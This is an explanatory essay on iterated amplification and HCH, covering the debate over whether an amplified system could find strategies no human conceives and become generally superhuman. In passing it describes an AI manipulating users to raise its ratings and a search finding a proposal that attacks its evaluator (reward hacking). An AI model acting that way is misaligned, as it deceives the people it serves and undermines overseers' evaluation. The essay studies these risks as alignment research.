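# Would iterated amplification become generally superhuman by finding strategies no human can conceive?

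## What is iterated amplification, and what would make it superhuman?

Iterated amplification is a proposed way to train an AI system to do work that people can neither do nor judge directly. AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described it in blog posts from 2016 onwards and in a 2018 paper with colleagues at OpenAI. It is also called iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA. A person answers hard questions with the help of many copies of a weak AI assistant. A new assistant then learns to give those answers on its own, and the person repeats the process with copies of this better assistant. Christiano hoped that after enough rounds the assistant would be far more capable than the person and still try to do what the person wanted. Researchers call an AI that tries to do what its operators want *aligned*, whether or not it succeeds.

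People disagree about how capable repeated rounds of amplification could make a system, and the argument often follows the same pattern. A critic names a hard task and asks how a person with many assistants would do it. When nobody can answer, a defender replies that the amplified system will find a way itself, because by then it will be smarter than anyone in the discussion. How convincing that reply is depends on how the scheme works and what "superhuman" means.

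### Work that nobody can mark

A machine-learning system improves by using a training signal, which measures how well it is doing. In the game of Go, a short program can provide the signal by counting the score. For labelling photographs, a person can supply the right answers. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the post that announced the method, describes jobs where neither source works, such as designing a complicated transit system or managing every detail of the security of a large computer network. No one person can do such a job or understand enough of it to judge whether someone else did it well.

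Waiting to see how a decision turns out can be slow. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system, where each data point about long-term results takes ten years to arrive. In practice, developers tend to pick a stand-in they can measure now, such as users' reported satisfaction. An AI that optimizes the stand-in hard enough may manipulate users into giving high ratings.

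Ajeya Cotra's summary of the scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, describes a spectrum of ways to train an AI system. At one end, developers reward the system for its eventual results and let it find its own methods. It can then discover strategies better than any that people use, but the developers have to specify what counts as a good result, and optimizing even an almost correct target could be disastrous. At the other end, the system copies a human expert, which is much safer but limits it to roughly the expert's ability. Cotra asks how anyone could build an AI that is both aligned and much more capable than the best humans if we only know how to align systems that copy us.

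The difficulty remains. In an August 2026 post on automating alignment research, Anthropic cites an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that an automated researcher can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because people with flawed judgement miss its errors. Anthropic responds by working on problems with objective benchmarks, while iterated amplification is meant for problems without them.

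### One round of the loop

Iterated amplification starts with a *policy*, a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does or answers. Suppose the current policy, A, is a question-answering model that is fast but not very good.

The round starts with amplification. A person, H, receives a question and a time limit. Within that limit, H can ask A any number of questions and use any other available tools. H's answer when the time runs out is the output of a new policy, A⁺. This policy is slow, and every answer takes a person's time and many runs of A, but at this point A⁺ only has to be better than A.

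In Christiano's illustration, H has twenty seconds to answer whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. When H asks A directly, A returns "I don't know". So H asks how to quantify solubility, and A replies that one measures how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. H then asks how much salt will dissolve in a litre of water, and A returns 360 grams. For sugar, it returns 2 kilograms. H answers that sugar is about six times more soluble than salt.

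A could supply both figures from the start but could not use them to settle the question, so H did that. A present-day chatbot could answer the salt and sugar question without this help, but the example is useful because we can see all of it. A could answer each sub-question, and H understood why each was worth asking. Splitting a task into parts that can be done separately and then recombined is called *decomposition*, and iterated amplification relies on it at every step.

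Then comes distillation. Engineers collect a great many questions together with the answers that A⁺ gave, and train a new model to produce those answers directly, without the sub-questions and without H. The new model will usually be somewhat worse than A⁺ and enormously faster. If it is still better than the old A, it takes A's place and the next round begins. In Cotra's notation the whole scheme fits on one line, which one runs over and over:

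A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A))

H stays the same throughout this process, as one commenter on Cotra's summary pointed out, and only the assistants change. In the fiftieth round, a person with ordinary abilities is still asking the questions.

A does not have to start out capable, either. Cotra assumes a first assistant of nearly human ability, but another commenter reports that Christiano said he would probably correct that wording. In the version that Christiano and colleagues built, A begins by answering at random. H gets no useful help from it, so H answers the easy questions alone, and A learns to copy those answers. H can then break slightly harder questions into easy ones, A learns the answers to the harder questions, and the process repeats. The amplified system is always modestly better than A alone, and the lead can be small. Ten copies that together do only 10 per cent better than one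 would be a poor use of ten employees, but they would still give A something to learn from.

Training takes far more examples than a person could work through, so Christiano and colleagues added a second model that learns to imitate how H chooses sub-questions and uses the replies to decide on an answer. This model then stands in for H to generate the examples A learns from. They expected H's part to be much easier to learn than the whole task.

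The amount of human work that the model imitates grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Suppose that H consults two assistants on each question, and that the assistants are useless at first. After one round, the model imitates one person working alone. After two rounds, it imitates a person with two such helpers, or three people in total. After *n* rounds, it imitates 2ⁿ − 1 people. With ten assistants per question, it imitates about 1.1 billion people after ten rounds. These figures assume that the model copies perfectly in every round, which no training method achieves.

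H's job also changes during training, from doing most of the thinking to mostly coordinating. Christiano and colleagues suggest that once A is very sophisticated, H might delegate even the job of finding a useful sub-question. The defender's reply starts from this possibility. If the assistants can help plan the work, the system may find a plan even when H can't think of one, though that isn't evidence that it will.

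The choice of distillation method also affects what the new model could ever produce. Developers who train the model to imitate A⁺ can aim at most to match A⁺'s answers. They could instead have A⁺ score the model's attempts, and train the model to earn high scores. The model might then find an answer that A⁺ would never have produced but can recognise as good. Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their 2018 work, and suspected that many important applications would need scoring.

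### The ideal tree and the trained system

Christiano considers how far the rounds could go if copying were perfect and computing power unlimited. He starts with an assistant that never answers anything. Amplifying it once gives H working alone. Amplifying it again gives H helpers who do what H does alone. However many times we repeat this, we can unpack the result into a vast arrangement of H's own steps, using only H's tools. Under some simple assumptions, the sequence converges to a limit that closely resembles what Christiano calls HCH.

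HCH is a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), which Christiano first posted in January 2016, describes a man named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine perfectly imitates how Hugh would answer if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on down an endless tree. Christiano offered this as his best precise definition of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he granted that it had plenty of problems.

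*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a non-profit that studied such arrangements, gives a small example in which each worker has fifteen minutes. The top worker needs to calculate 351 × 5,019. It asks one copy of itself for 300 × 5,019, another for 50 × 5,019, and a third for 1 × 5,019, then adds the replies to get 1,761,669. The idealized version assumes that every reply comes back instantly. Otherwise the whole tree's work would have to fit inside the top worker's fifteen minutes, and the tree would add little.

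Readers have had trouble seeing how the consulting ever stops. Richard Kennaway, commenting on Christiano's post, observed that if the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, then the simulated Hugh must do the same, and so must the next. Another commenter, Vaniver, replied that the consulting goes on forever, with no work done, if Hugh passes every question on unchanged, but ends if he answers what he can and passes on only smaller pieces. For example, Hugh might ask for three lemmas to help prove a conjecture, and the copies might ask for lemmas of their own, until a copy gets one he can prove without help. Christiano agreed that if the questions don't reliably get smaller, the definition doesn't pick out a single HCH. Several sets of answers may then satisfy it, including bad ones, and he did not expect training to find a good one by luck.

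Plain HCH also has a communication problem. Whatever a copy is to know about the task has to fit into the messages it receives. As Ought points out, such a tree could not even sort a list of a million items, because nobody could convey the list to the first worker. *Strong HCH* is Christiano's variant that loosens this. Its copies can send follow-up messages to one another and can read and write a shared external memory. They can also pass pointers, which refer to a piece of data, or to another copy, without spelling it out. A worker can then direct the sorting of a list that no worker ever reads in full. (In his later writing Christiano often uses the bare name HCH for the strong variant, while most other people use it for the plain tree, which has caused a fair amount of confusion.)

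Nobody can build either tree, since it would take an unlimited supply of copies of one person and a way to freeze each copy until the replies came in. Training instead produces a single neural network of limited size that gives its answer directly. If all goes well, Christiano and colleagues write, it "approximates" (their quotation marks) an exponentially large team of copies of H. H's decompositions are used only to generate training examples, one level at a time, and the finished network doesn't need the tree. It may reach the same answers in a completely different way, using rules of thumb that treat the problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because solving an interesting problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than considering it all at once.

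So "a strategy that no human can conceive" might mean a plan that the tree carries out as a whole while each copy sees only a fragment, or a shortcut inside the network that reproduces a comprehensible tree's answer by incomprehensible means. The defender's reply works only with the first meaning, because a shortcut only speeds up reaching answers that people could have found themselves, given time.

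The trained system has a limit that the ideal tree lacks. Christiano defines HCHᴾ, for a prediction algorithm P, as P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. This is easier to build than P's prediction of what the ideal tree would say, but it will generally predict worse, and it cannot be more capable than P. Christiano said he didn't know whether it would be as capable as P, and his intuition was that it probably would not. He was more hopeful about a version in which a reinforcement learner maximises the evaluation of a person who consults that same system before judging. A proof that HCH could solve a problem does not show that either trained system would solve it.

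### Superhuman compared with whom?

People use the word "superhuman" for achievements of wildly different size, and some of them come cheap.

In the weakest sense, a system is superhuman if it does better than one person who has the same amount of time. Working faster and running many copies is enough for that. The first assistant in Cotra's account has no new abilities, but it runs much faster than H, and H can run many copies of it at once. If H works as a personal assistant, one copy can find a time for the client's team meetings while others order lunch and balance the budget. A chief executive with a large staff can also do better than one person, without the staff using strategies that no human can conceive.

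Doing better than the best expert in one field is much harder. Machines have done it in Go, and Cotra models her account of the loop on a Go program, AlphaGo Zero, which learned to predict the moves its own slow search would select. Such success may be limited to that one field, and it doesn't show what the same method would do in a field with no score.

A system is *generally superhuman* if it is better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. This is the natural reading of Cotra's question, and the tasks that Christiano and colleagues mention (economic policy, the scientific frontier, network security) are varied enough to support it. Because the standard is so broad, a system can be the best in the world at a hundred things and still fail it if there is a large family of tasks that neither humans nor the system can split into manageable parts.

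A still higher standard is to outdo everything that humanity could achieve in several centuries. HCH invites this comparison because its tree grows so fast. Suppose that each copy of the person works for a day and consults ten others. Ten levels of the tree then contain about 1.1 billion working days, fewer than the world's eight billion people live through in a single day. Sixteen levels contain more days than those eight billion people would live through in three hundred years. But every day is worked by a copy of the same person, who starts afresh each time, knows only what that person knows and learns nothing from experiment unless somebody adds a way to run one. The amount of labour therefore doesn't settle whether it would add up to three centuries of science.

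Christiano was fairly optimistic that a human thinking for long enough could reach what we would now call superhuman performance. He added that amplification requires a stronger guarantee, because the thinking has to happen within a particular structure.

### What the scheme has to match

Christiano's goal is aligned AI that is competitive with AI built without solving alignment. He argues that the further aligned AI falls short of this benchmark, the more pressure everyone will face to give up on alignment and accept the risk. One reader of his work put the target at 90 per cent of the unaligned competitor's efficiency, whatever the objective.

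The requirement therefore depends on how capable unaligned systems are, and it rises as they improve. While they beat people only at particular jobs, iterated amplification only has to match them at those jobs. Christiano expected developers to train many separate systems with narrower skills. Once unaligned systems are better than the best experts at nearly everything, iterated amplification has to be generally superhuman too. It has to surpass what humanity would achieve in the next three centuries only if an unaligned system can.

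To match a rival, the system must also match its costs. Cotra thinks it reasonable to expect that the finished system will be about as cheap to run as its competitors, since it is just another learned model trained in an unusual way. She leaves open how expensive the training would be.

The scheme could miss this target and still be worth having. Christiano accepts that an aligned system might help people in important ways even if it made poorer use of the available data and computing power, and he has come to doubt that the scheme scales without limit. A system that did in a week what a thousand competent people could do in ten years would be very useful, even if those people would have come up with all the same ideas.

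Matching every rival is much harder. An unaligned AI trained purely on results can stumble on a strategy that no person would have thought of, and training will reinforce the strategy because it works. To keep up, the amplified system has to find something equally good through questions that a person, or assistants acting on that person's behalf, thought to ask. A critic can show that it can't keep up by finding just one important kind of task where the unaligned AI succeeds but no such series of questions leads to the answer.

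## Does "we cannot think of a solution" show that a system which finds one is superhuman?

A defender may reply that the amplified system will find a way to do a task that has stumped everyone in the discussion, but this would not necessarily make the system generally superhuman.

### The exchange behind the argument

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, raised this question in the comments under his *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018). He and Christiano were discussing how workers who see only small pieces of text could match the best machine translator. The only way Wei Dai could think of was for the workers to do the translator's arithmetic by hand. Christiano replied that they could use a different method and get better results. Wei Dai asked whether Christiano had such a method in mind, or just thought that the system would find one if amplified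 enough. If the latter, he asked, would the system be generally superhuman by then, "since you and I can't think of such a way?"

Christiano didn't say that the system would work it out. He said that a naive approach would probably do, and sketched one. So nobody in the thread put forward the whole argument, and the version below is a reconstruction from Wei Dai's question:

1. Neither the critic nor the defender can say how the amplified system would do a certain hard task.
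2. The system will find a way to do it all the same.
3. Finding a way that no human can conceive is a superhuman feat.
4. Nothing is special about this task, so the system could do the same for other hard tasks.
5. The system is therefore generally superhuman.

The first premise is about two people who can't say how to do something, but the third is about something no human can conceive. Whether the argument works depends largely on what "can't conceive" means.

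### Who can't conceive of it?

"We cannot think of a solution" might mean only that two people failed to think of a method in an afternoon. In that case the first premise is true but unremarkable, because the way critics choose their examples more or less guarantees it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains why in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). Christiano had challenged him to name a bottleneck that the scheme couldn't get past. Yudkowsky found this hard, partly because the clearest example would be a task that nobody yet has a crisp algorithm for. He chose the invention of Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks. If a task had a known algorithm, the workers could follow it and there would be nothing to argue about, so a good challenge is nearly always one that the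 defender can't answer on the spot.

Nor does it take much to outdo two people. Suppose they work on the problem for a full week, weekend included. That is 14 person-days. Now take a tree in which each worker puts ten sub-questions to ten copies, with six levels below the top worker:

1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,111,111 workers

If each of them works for one day, the tree does about 3,000 person-years of work, nearly 80,000 times as much as the two people. It could find a method that they missed just by trying many more ideas, as a large research institute might. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, likens a useful assistant to a thousand people working for ten years. That is still only a big team, though it would do about three times as much work as this tree.

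The count also makes the tree look more capable than it may be. A million of the workers are on the bottom level, with nobody to consult, so nine-tenths of the labour goes into questions that one person can settle alone in a day. If every worker sends out all ten questions at once, a line of thought from the top of the tree to the bottom passes through seven workers and gets seven days, no more than each of the two people had. Workers who ask their questions one at a time can build longer chains, but they have to spend part of their day reading each reply before asking the next question. Copies of the same person will also tend to have the same ideas, so some of the 3,000 years will be spent on duplicated work.

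The time each worker has may matter more than the total time. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Christiano asked Alex Zhu, who wrote the FAQ, whether he thought that 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, couldn't match one scientist working for a year. Zhu said he would be surprised if they couldn't. He was more sceptical about a trillion scientists with ten minutes each, although they would have about ten thousand times as much working time in total. He thought a scientist with a week could spend a day or two absorbing what earlier ones had found and still have time to add something, which isn't possible in ten minutes.

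"Can't conceive" might instead mean that no living expert could think of a method. A system that found one would then be superhuman at that task by the ordinary standard, so the third premise holds. But there is then no good reason to believe the first premise, because two people's failure to find a method is little evidence of what every expert could do with time and money. What experts can conceive of also changes. *Strong uncontainability*, a reference entry on agents whose best strategies we couldn't recognise in advance as solutions, gives the example of a tenth-century observer, who couldn't have verified the best solutions modern science and technology could offer to most real-world problems. The people who developed those solutions were no cleverer as a species than people in the tenth century, but they had a thousand years of other people's work to build on.

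In its strongest sense, "we cannot think of a solution" means that no human could ever conceive of one, however long they had. Such strategies may exist. Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, argues that human language is "horribly limited" and that this limits our thinking. But Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that amplification doesn't work better than letting the human think for arbitrarily long. He didn't regard this as a strong objection because he was optimistic about what people could work out in that time. If he is right about the limit, though, the ideal tree can't find a strategy that is beyond every possible human. A model trained on scores might still find one through trial and error in training, but that would need its own evidence.

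So two people being stumped doesn't support both the first and third premises under any of these meanings. The third premise is false under any meaning for which their being stumped is enough to establish the first. If we choose a meaning that makes the third plausible, somebody still has to show that the first is true.

### From one task to nearly all of them

Finding a method that nobody foresaw might not take much intelligence. Christiano gives the example of a random circuit of 20 logic gates hidden in a box, where an observer can see only the inputs and outputs. At some point, he says, the observer has to guess and check. A simple program that guesses fast enough could find a matching circuit that no person could have named beforehand, even though the program would be useless for anything else.

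In *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when we can't hold all of its possible strategies in our minds. Usually this is because the agent is smarter than we are. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play at least as well by making those moves. But Yudkowsky also allows for an AI that searches a part of the strategy space that humans handle badly. Such an AI could surprise us repeatedly and still be less competent than a person overall.

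Even real superiority can be confined to one domain. Yudkowsky points out that a novice playing a strong chess program can't imagine everything it might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock over the pieces.

The fourth premise therefore needs some reason to think that hard tasks are alike in the relevant way. Wei Dai himself doubted that they are, and later in the thread he noted that nobody had shown that workers with small inputs could do everything. Even if they could, some abilities might need many more rounds of amplification than others, so at any given stage the system could be "very smart in some ways and dumb in others". The scheme also depends on both splitting up tasks and machine learning, so the system will be bad in any area where either works badly.

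Christiano proposed a game that could provide a track record of splitting up hard tasks. A critic names a task that seems hard to split up, Christiano suggests a way to split it, and the critic looks for a piece that is still too hard. He said that he had formed his intuition by playing this game, and that it seemed very hard to get stuck. Wins in this game are better evidence than examples he picked himself, because the critic is looking for weak points. But whenever Christiano wins a round, a person has thought of a method, so the game can support the view that people will find ways to split up most tasks without directly supporting the claim that the system will succeed where people can't.

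The argument does work against one kind of defender, someone who sincerely gives the same reply whatever task the critic names. This defender is already assuming that the system can do all of those tasks, and so that it will be generally superhuman. The five steps only make that assumption explicit. Wei Dai's question may be best read as asking Christiano what he would have to believe if he gave that reply, which is a fair question whether or not the belief is true.

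### A dilemma about success

The amplified system will fail at many of the tasks that critics name unless it can find strategies that its designers didn't foresee. If it can, the case for its safety has to cover strategies that nobody has examined.

Zhu described a version of this in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. His example was the task of working out how to upload a human mind to a computer and run it at 10,000 times normal speed. However people divided up the problem, he thought, it would take the equivalent of at least a year of a competent scientist's general reasoning, with new knowledge building on earlier knowledge. No single worker would follow that reasoning. The workers would be more like components in a computer running another mind, and nobody knows how to make sure such a mind is safe. They might cause a catastrophe unless they recognised the danger and stopped, leaving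 the task undone.

Christiano disagreed with the first step. He saw no reason why a year of work on uploading couldn't be divided into weeks, since different people can explore different approaches and test different hypotheses. Zhu accepted this for weeks but not for minutes, so they disagreed about how small the pieces can get.

Christiano is also willing to let the system fail sometimes. In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. He then said in the discussion that he was "fine with" amplification failing at a task if a reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error from rewards, couldn't solve it either. Zhu's FAQ likewise says the goal is a tool that helps its operators substantially, not one that solves every problem. The scheme doesn't aim, for example, to build an assistant that can make centuries'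 worth of philosophical progress. Such failures are acceptable if the goal is less than general superhuman ability, at least while rival systems fail in the same ways.

They do need the system to detect when it is failing. Commenting on Wei Dai's post, Christiano wrote that the system is "free to admit ignorance or delegate to a different process" on some long-run questions, such as how to keep improving its understanding of what people value. Wei Dai replied that it would have to be competent enough to realise that it should do so. A system that improvises a method without a theory behind it may not detect where the method stops working.

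People can rule out a strategy without foreseeing it. A chess novice can't predict a single good move, but can still exclude a whole class of actions, because a chess program can only output moves. Outside formal games, such limits are harder to find. The entry *rich domain* describes a domain as rich, relative to us, when we can't search it for all the best strategies and can't easily use its known rules to set absolute limits on what might happen. Its examples range from tic-tac-toe, treated as a purely logical game, to the real world, where a generally capable assistant would have to work.

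Christiano tries to make the system safe through how it searches. A commenter on the prize post asked whether amplification could reproduce creative insight, where a solution pops into someone's head after long thought. Christiano answered that this would be easy if alignment didn't matter, because the amplification step could include an exhaustive search. The difficult part is searching without also optimizing for something harmful. For example, he wrote in the comments on Yudkowsky's post that a powerful search for a proposal that passes an evaluation may find one that attacks the evaluator. The evaluator can be much larger than the search, but he left open whether it could be made secure enough.

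The dilemma isn't a refutation, because people could accept some failures or find a safety argument that covers strategies they haven't seen. But if defenders answer doubts about ability by pointing to discoveries nobody can foresee, they can't answer doubts about safety by describing only methods people already understand.

### Is "it will figure it out" an empty answer?

Wei Dai worried that if the system could learn to do general scientific research, nobody could show that iterated amplification was hopeless by naming a task the system seemed unable to do, because a defender could always say that it would invent whatever tools it needed.

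Christiano defended the scheme differently. He said that a reinforcement-learning agent has some mechanism for improving from experience that doesn't depend on scientific research, and that amplification should use the same mechanism. He also recognised that an unrestricted version of the reply would prove far too much. If the tree could do any work at any stage, people could do all their research on aligned AI inside it and hand over to the resulting system, and the whole problem would be "mostly trivial". The restriction is that a machine-learning model has to be able to learn every skill the process requires. An intermediate skill may sometimes be harder to learn than the final task, and then the scheme can stall even though the ideal tree would succeed.

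Still, proponents of a method for improving reasoning don't have to list its results in advance. The engineers who built Deep Blue couldn't have written down its winning moves, but they could explain why looking further ahead should lead to better moves, and they would have found out they were wrong if it had kept losing. Someone who says that an amplified system will figure things out likewise needs a reason to expect progress on this kind of task and a result that would count as failure. Such a result is especially hard to specify for iterated amplification, which is meant for work that nobody can easily evaluate.

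People also disagree about who has the burden of proof. In the prize post, Christiano acknowledged that the approach had plenty of possible problems, so a convincing critic would have to show that the natural ways of fixing a problem also fail. When a commenter asked how anyone could establish that, he said he didn't expect a rigorous proof, only informal reasons to conclude that nobody would find a way around the problem. He also accepted that the approach wouldn't be promising just because nobody had proved it was doomed. Half of the prize money went to Wei Dai's post and the discussion around it, which Christiano called a reasonable but not decisive objection.

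This seems a sensible standard for deciding whether to continue the research. The scheme needs only a fair chance of working, and a critic who can't see how it would work hasn't shown that it won't. But anyone who claims that the finished system will be generally superhuman, or that people can safely rely on it, needs positive evidence, which a critic's failure to disprove the claim doesn't provide.

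Christiano suggested that he and Yudkowsky settle the matter by "actually run[ning] the experiment", once Yudkowsky had said more precisely what he expected to fail. Christiano thought there was a good chance that people could learn to split tasks like Yudkowsky's into tiny pieces without acting as mere components, and he was optimistic that good demonstrations would appear within a year or two. Two years later, a reader asked whether they had, and another answered, "I think not." Christiano replied that progress on easier questions had been reasonable but much slower than he had hoped. He invited the reader to come back in another year and, if things didn't look much better, to treat that as further evidence against his view.

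## Can many short-lived workers reach an idea that none of them could hold?

*Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* gives the invention of Hessian-free optimization as something an amplified system might never manage. In Yudkowsky's example, the workers are all copies of one agent, and each copy runs for at most a day. The agent is smart but starts out knowing only arithmetic. By the end of its day it can get as far as understanding algebra, but Hessian-free optimization depends on calculus. The workers also aren't allowed to invent it by carrying out, step by step, the program of another AI that could.

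The one-day limit comes from the training method, as Yudkowsky understood it. A model that learns by imitation needs many examples of people at work, and nobody could collect enough of them if each one took a person a month. Yudkowsky thought that a civilization of long-lived Paul Christianos could do nice things, but he wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day each would ever invent fire or the wheel.

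### What the workers would have to invent

A neural network has many adjustable settings, called parameters, and training changes them to reduce the network's error. We can picture the error as the height of a landscape and the current settings as a spot on it. The standard method, gradient descent, measures the slope at that spot and takes a step downhill.

Gradient descent works badly in a long narrow valley, the example Martens (2010) uses to explain the problem in *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization*. Large steps bounce between the walls, while small steps barely move along the floor. Suppose the ground curves 100 times as sharply across the valley as along it. With a step size that suits the sharp direction, each step covers 1 per cent of the remaining distance along the floor, so getting halfway takes 69 steps. On a real network, training can slow down so much that it seems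 to have reached the bottom when it is still on a gentle slope.

Newton's method also measures the curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes. It divides the slope by the curvature in each direction, so it takes longer steps where the ground bends gently than where it bends sharply. In the perfectly regular valley above, it would reach the lowest point in one step. But the table of curvatures, called the Hessian, has an entry for every pair of parameters, which means a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters.

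Hessian-free optimization uses the curvature without ever writing out the table. To find out how the slope changes in some direction *d*, we can measure it where we are, measure it again after a tiny step of size ε, subtract, and divide by ε:

H*d* ≈ (∇f(θ + ε*d*) − ∇f(θ)) / ε

Here θ is the list of current settings, ∇f is the slope and H is the Hessian. One extra measurement of the slope gives the product of H and *d*. The conjugate gradient algorithm can find a good step using only such products. It may need as many rounds as there are parameters to find the perfect step, but it usually finds a good one much sooner, so Martens stops it early.

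Yudkowsky wanted an idea without a simple human metaphor. People can partly understand second derivatives by thinking about acceleration, and the valley gives a fair impression of what the method is for. But someone who has only heard about the valley couldn't build a working version of the method. Yudkowsky thought that no obvious metaphor would be good enough for engineering, and that even if one existed, a person who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to come up with it.

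Human researchers invented the method in pieces. Optimization researchers had studied the basic idea for decades, and in 1994 Pearlmutter published an exact way to compute the products for neural networks. In 2002, Schraudolph extended this to the Gauss-Newton matrix, a better-behaved substitute for the Hessian. Martens found that off-the-shelf versions didn't work for training neural networks and made several changes, including adding a rule for adjusting how far to trust the curvature estimate. So the work was divided among people who had never planned it together. But they all knew calculus, and Martens had to understand enough of the pieces at once to see how to combine them.

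A system that missed this idea might also have done the same job another way. Three years later, in *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning*, Sutskever, Martens and colleagues (2013) used gradient descent with carefully chosen starting values and momentum to match results that had previously required Hessian-free optimization. Momentum does have an everyday metaphor, a heavy ball that keeps rolling. Yudkowsky called his example slightly obsolete, since nobody used the method any more.

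Still, making fuller use of curvature can greatly reduce the number of training steps. In tests on language models, *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (2025) compared an idealized method that uses the full Gauss-Newton matrix with SOAP, a strong practical method that uses curvature more crudely. The idealized method reached the target in 54 steps and SOAP in 292. A system that could only find ideas with good metaphors would have missed this improvement or had to reach it another way.

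### The relativity textbook

Christiano had set himself a similar problem in 2016. Many copies of one person who has never come across calculus have to write a very good textbook about general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, and each copy works for a single day. The most natural approaches need at least one copy to understand the theory, but there may be nothing you could show this person in a day that would make them understand it. The understanding therefore has to be spread over many copies, who must still somehow write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly.

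Christiano calls a line between weaker and stronger policies an *obstruction* if an amplification procedure can't cross it. He thought the most interesting candidate was a concept slightly too complicated for any one copy to understand, and he concluded that "this sounds like a hard problem". The usual ways of organizing a team mostly don't address it, because when a job requires somebody to understand general relativity, a member of an ordinary team can go away and learn it.

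The textbook may be the easier of the two cases, because physicists have already worked out the theory and the textbook's writers might be able to draw on what those physicists wrote. Yudkowsky's workers have to come up with something new. Christiano later said he didn't think designing Hessian-free optimization was among the harder cases.

People can carry out a procedure they don't understand. Ought describes several ways for workers with fifteen minutes each to pass a task along. In the simplest, each worker reads the last one's notes, improves them and stops, so the notes can never be longer than one person can read and revise in fifteen minutes. Pointers get around this limit by letting workers pass on information without reading it. In Ought's example, a worker who needs to multiply 300 by 5,019 sends a question that reaches the next worker as "What is #1 * #2?" That worker can open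 #2 and see 5,019, or leave both numbers closed and pass them on with a narrower question, such as whether #1 equals 1.

With pointers and a way to hand on work, such a system can run any program a computer can. Each worker might look at one symbol on a long tape, replace it according to a rule, and move along. So if there is a program that invents Hessian-free optimization, the workers can run it. But somebody still has to find that program, and Yudkowsky had ruled out the case where the program is just another AI. He compared the workers in that case to an immortal dog trained to operate the machine, and much of his safety worry is about what the machine might then do.

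### Splitting the knowledge as well as the work

Christiano argues in the comments on Yudkowsky's post that the workers have to break up the knowledge too. They need to be able to pass around a theory in which reality is described only as the one thing that satisfies two constraints, A and B. One worker is responsible for A and another for B, and nobody has to know both.

A small puzzle shows what this would involve. Carol has to identify a whole number from 1 to 15. Alice knows only that it leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and Bob knows only that it leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Carol knows neither fact, but she can test any guess by asking Alice and Bob. Alice will reject 13, but both will accept 8, the only number in the range that fits both facts.

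Now suppose Carol wants to know whether the number is even. Neither Alice nor Bob can tell her, because Alice's fact leaves 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14, and Bob's leaves 3, 8 and 13. The answer follows only from both facts together, so somebody has to combine them, for example by checking each of Alice's candidates with Bob. That is easy with five candidates, but a physical theory leaves open vastly more possibilities, so Carol would need a better way to find out what A and B jointly imply.

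In mathematics, people can often reach such an idea through a chain of small formal steps. For example, finding the slope of x² is a calculus problem, but a worker who knows algebra can expand (x + ε)² − x², divide by ε, and get 2x + ε. Another can apply a rule for dropping ε, which leaves 2x. Neither needs to know that they have differentiated something. The formula that lets Martens avoid writing out the Hessian also takes only a subtraction and a division, once somebody has supplied the slopes.

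Yudkowsky had used calculus as his example in an earlier discussion, and Christiano replied that nothing you can formalize could be a counterexample, because people can distribute the formal representations quite easily. He sees intuition as useful because it quickly reaches conclusions that would take a long time to derive formally. Amplification should work well here, since it can replace a little fast work with an enormous amount of slow work.

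This seems right about using knowledge that somebody has already formalized, but it's less clear that it covers invention. Before Martens could apply any formula, he had to suspect that curvature was the problem. Some researchers had blamed bad local optima, hollows in the landscape where training gets stuck, but he argued that these were mostly an illusion. Workers who can do every step of the algebra might still not think to check whether curvature was the problem, although once somebody suggested it, they could work out what it predicted and test it.

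Christiano asked his critics more narrowly whether modern science had developed any understanding that many short-lived people couldn't share well enough to answer the questions a long-lived expert could. To answer yes, a critic would have to point to expertise that nobody can write down, or that stops being useful when written down. Christiano also accepted that manipulating symbols without understanding them creates a safety problem, because the workers may not be able to tell whether a theory only makes predictions or also does something harmful.

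### A week or ten minutes

However well the workers divide the knowledge, each of them has to take in some of it before adding anything. This is why Zhu was content with scientists working for a week each but sceptical about scientists with only ten minutes. Ten million of the ten-minute scientists would have about 190 years of working time between them, but he thought they couldn't match even one scientist's week unless they became "human transistors".

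Zhu said he might revise the ten-minute limit. Even thirty minutes seemed too short to him, so by his estimate Ought's fifteen-minute workers would have too little time. He also assumed that all the scientists start with the same knowledge.

He explained his intuition with a Slate Star Codex post about alchemists, who can think only as far as a lifetime allows. They partly overcome this limit by condensing what they learn for the next generation, but each new alchemist still has to spend part of a life absorbing it. Zhu expected the copies in HCH to face the same constraint, and much more severely if they each worked for about thirty minutes instead of about thirty years.

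Zhu guesses that catching up would take each scientist a day or two. If it takes a day and a half, a scientist with a week has five and a half days for new work, and 67 scientists working one after another would do as much as one scientist does in a year. Christiano had proposed 100,000 scientists, far more than that would require.

But catching up could take longer as the work progresses. Suppose that each day of progress adds one hour of reading for each newcomer. After 168 days, a newcomer would spend the entire 168-hour week catching up. The scientists could never get further than that, whether there were a hundred of them or 100,000, and the one scientist who worked all year would get much further. So the disagreement depends less on the number of workers than on how much each one has to absorb, and whether that amount keeps growing.

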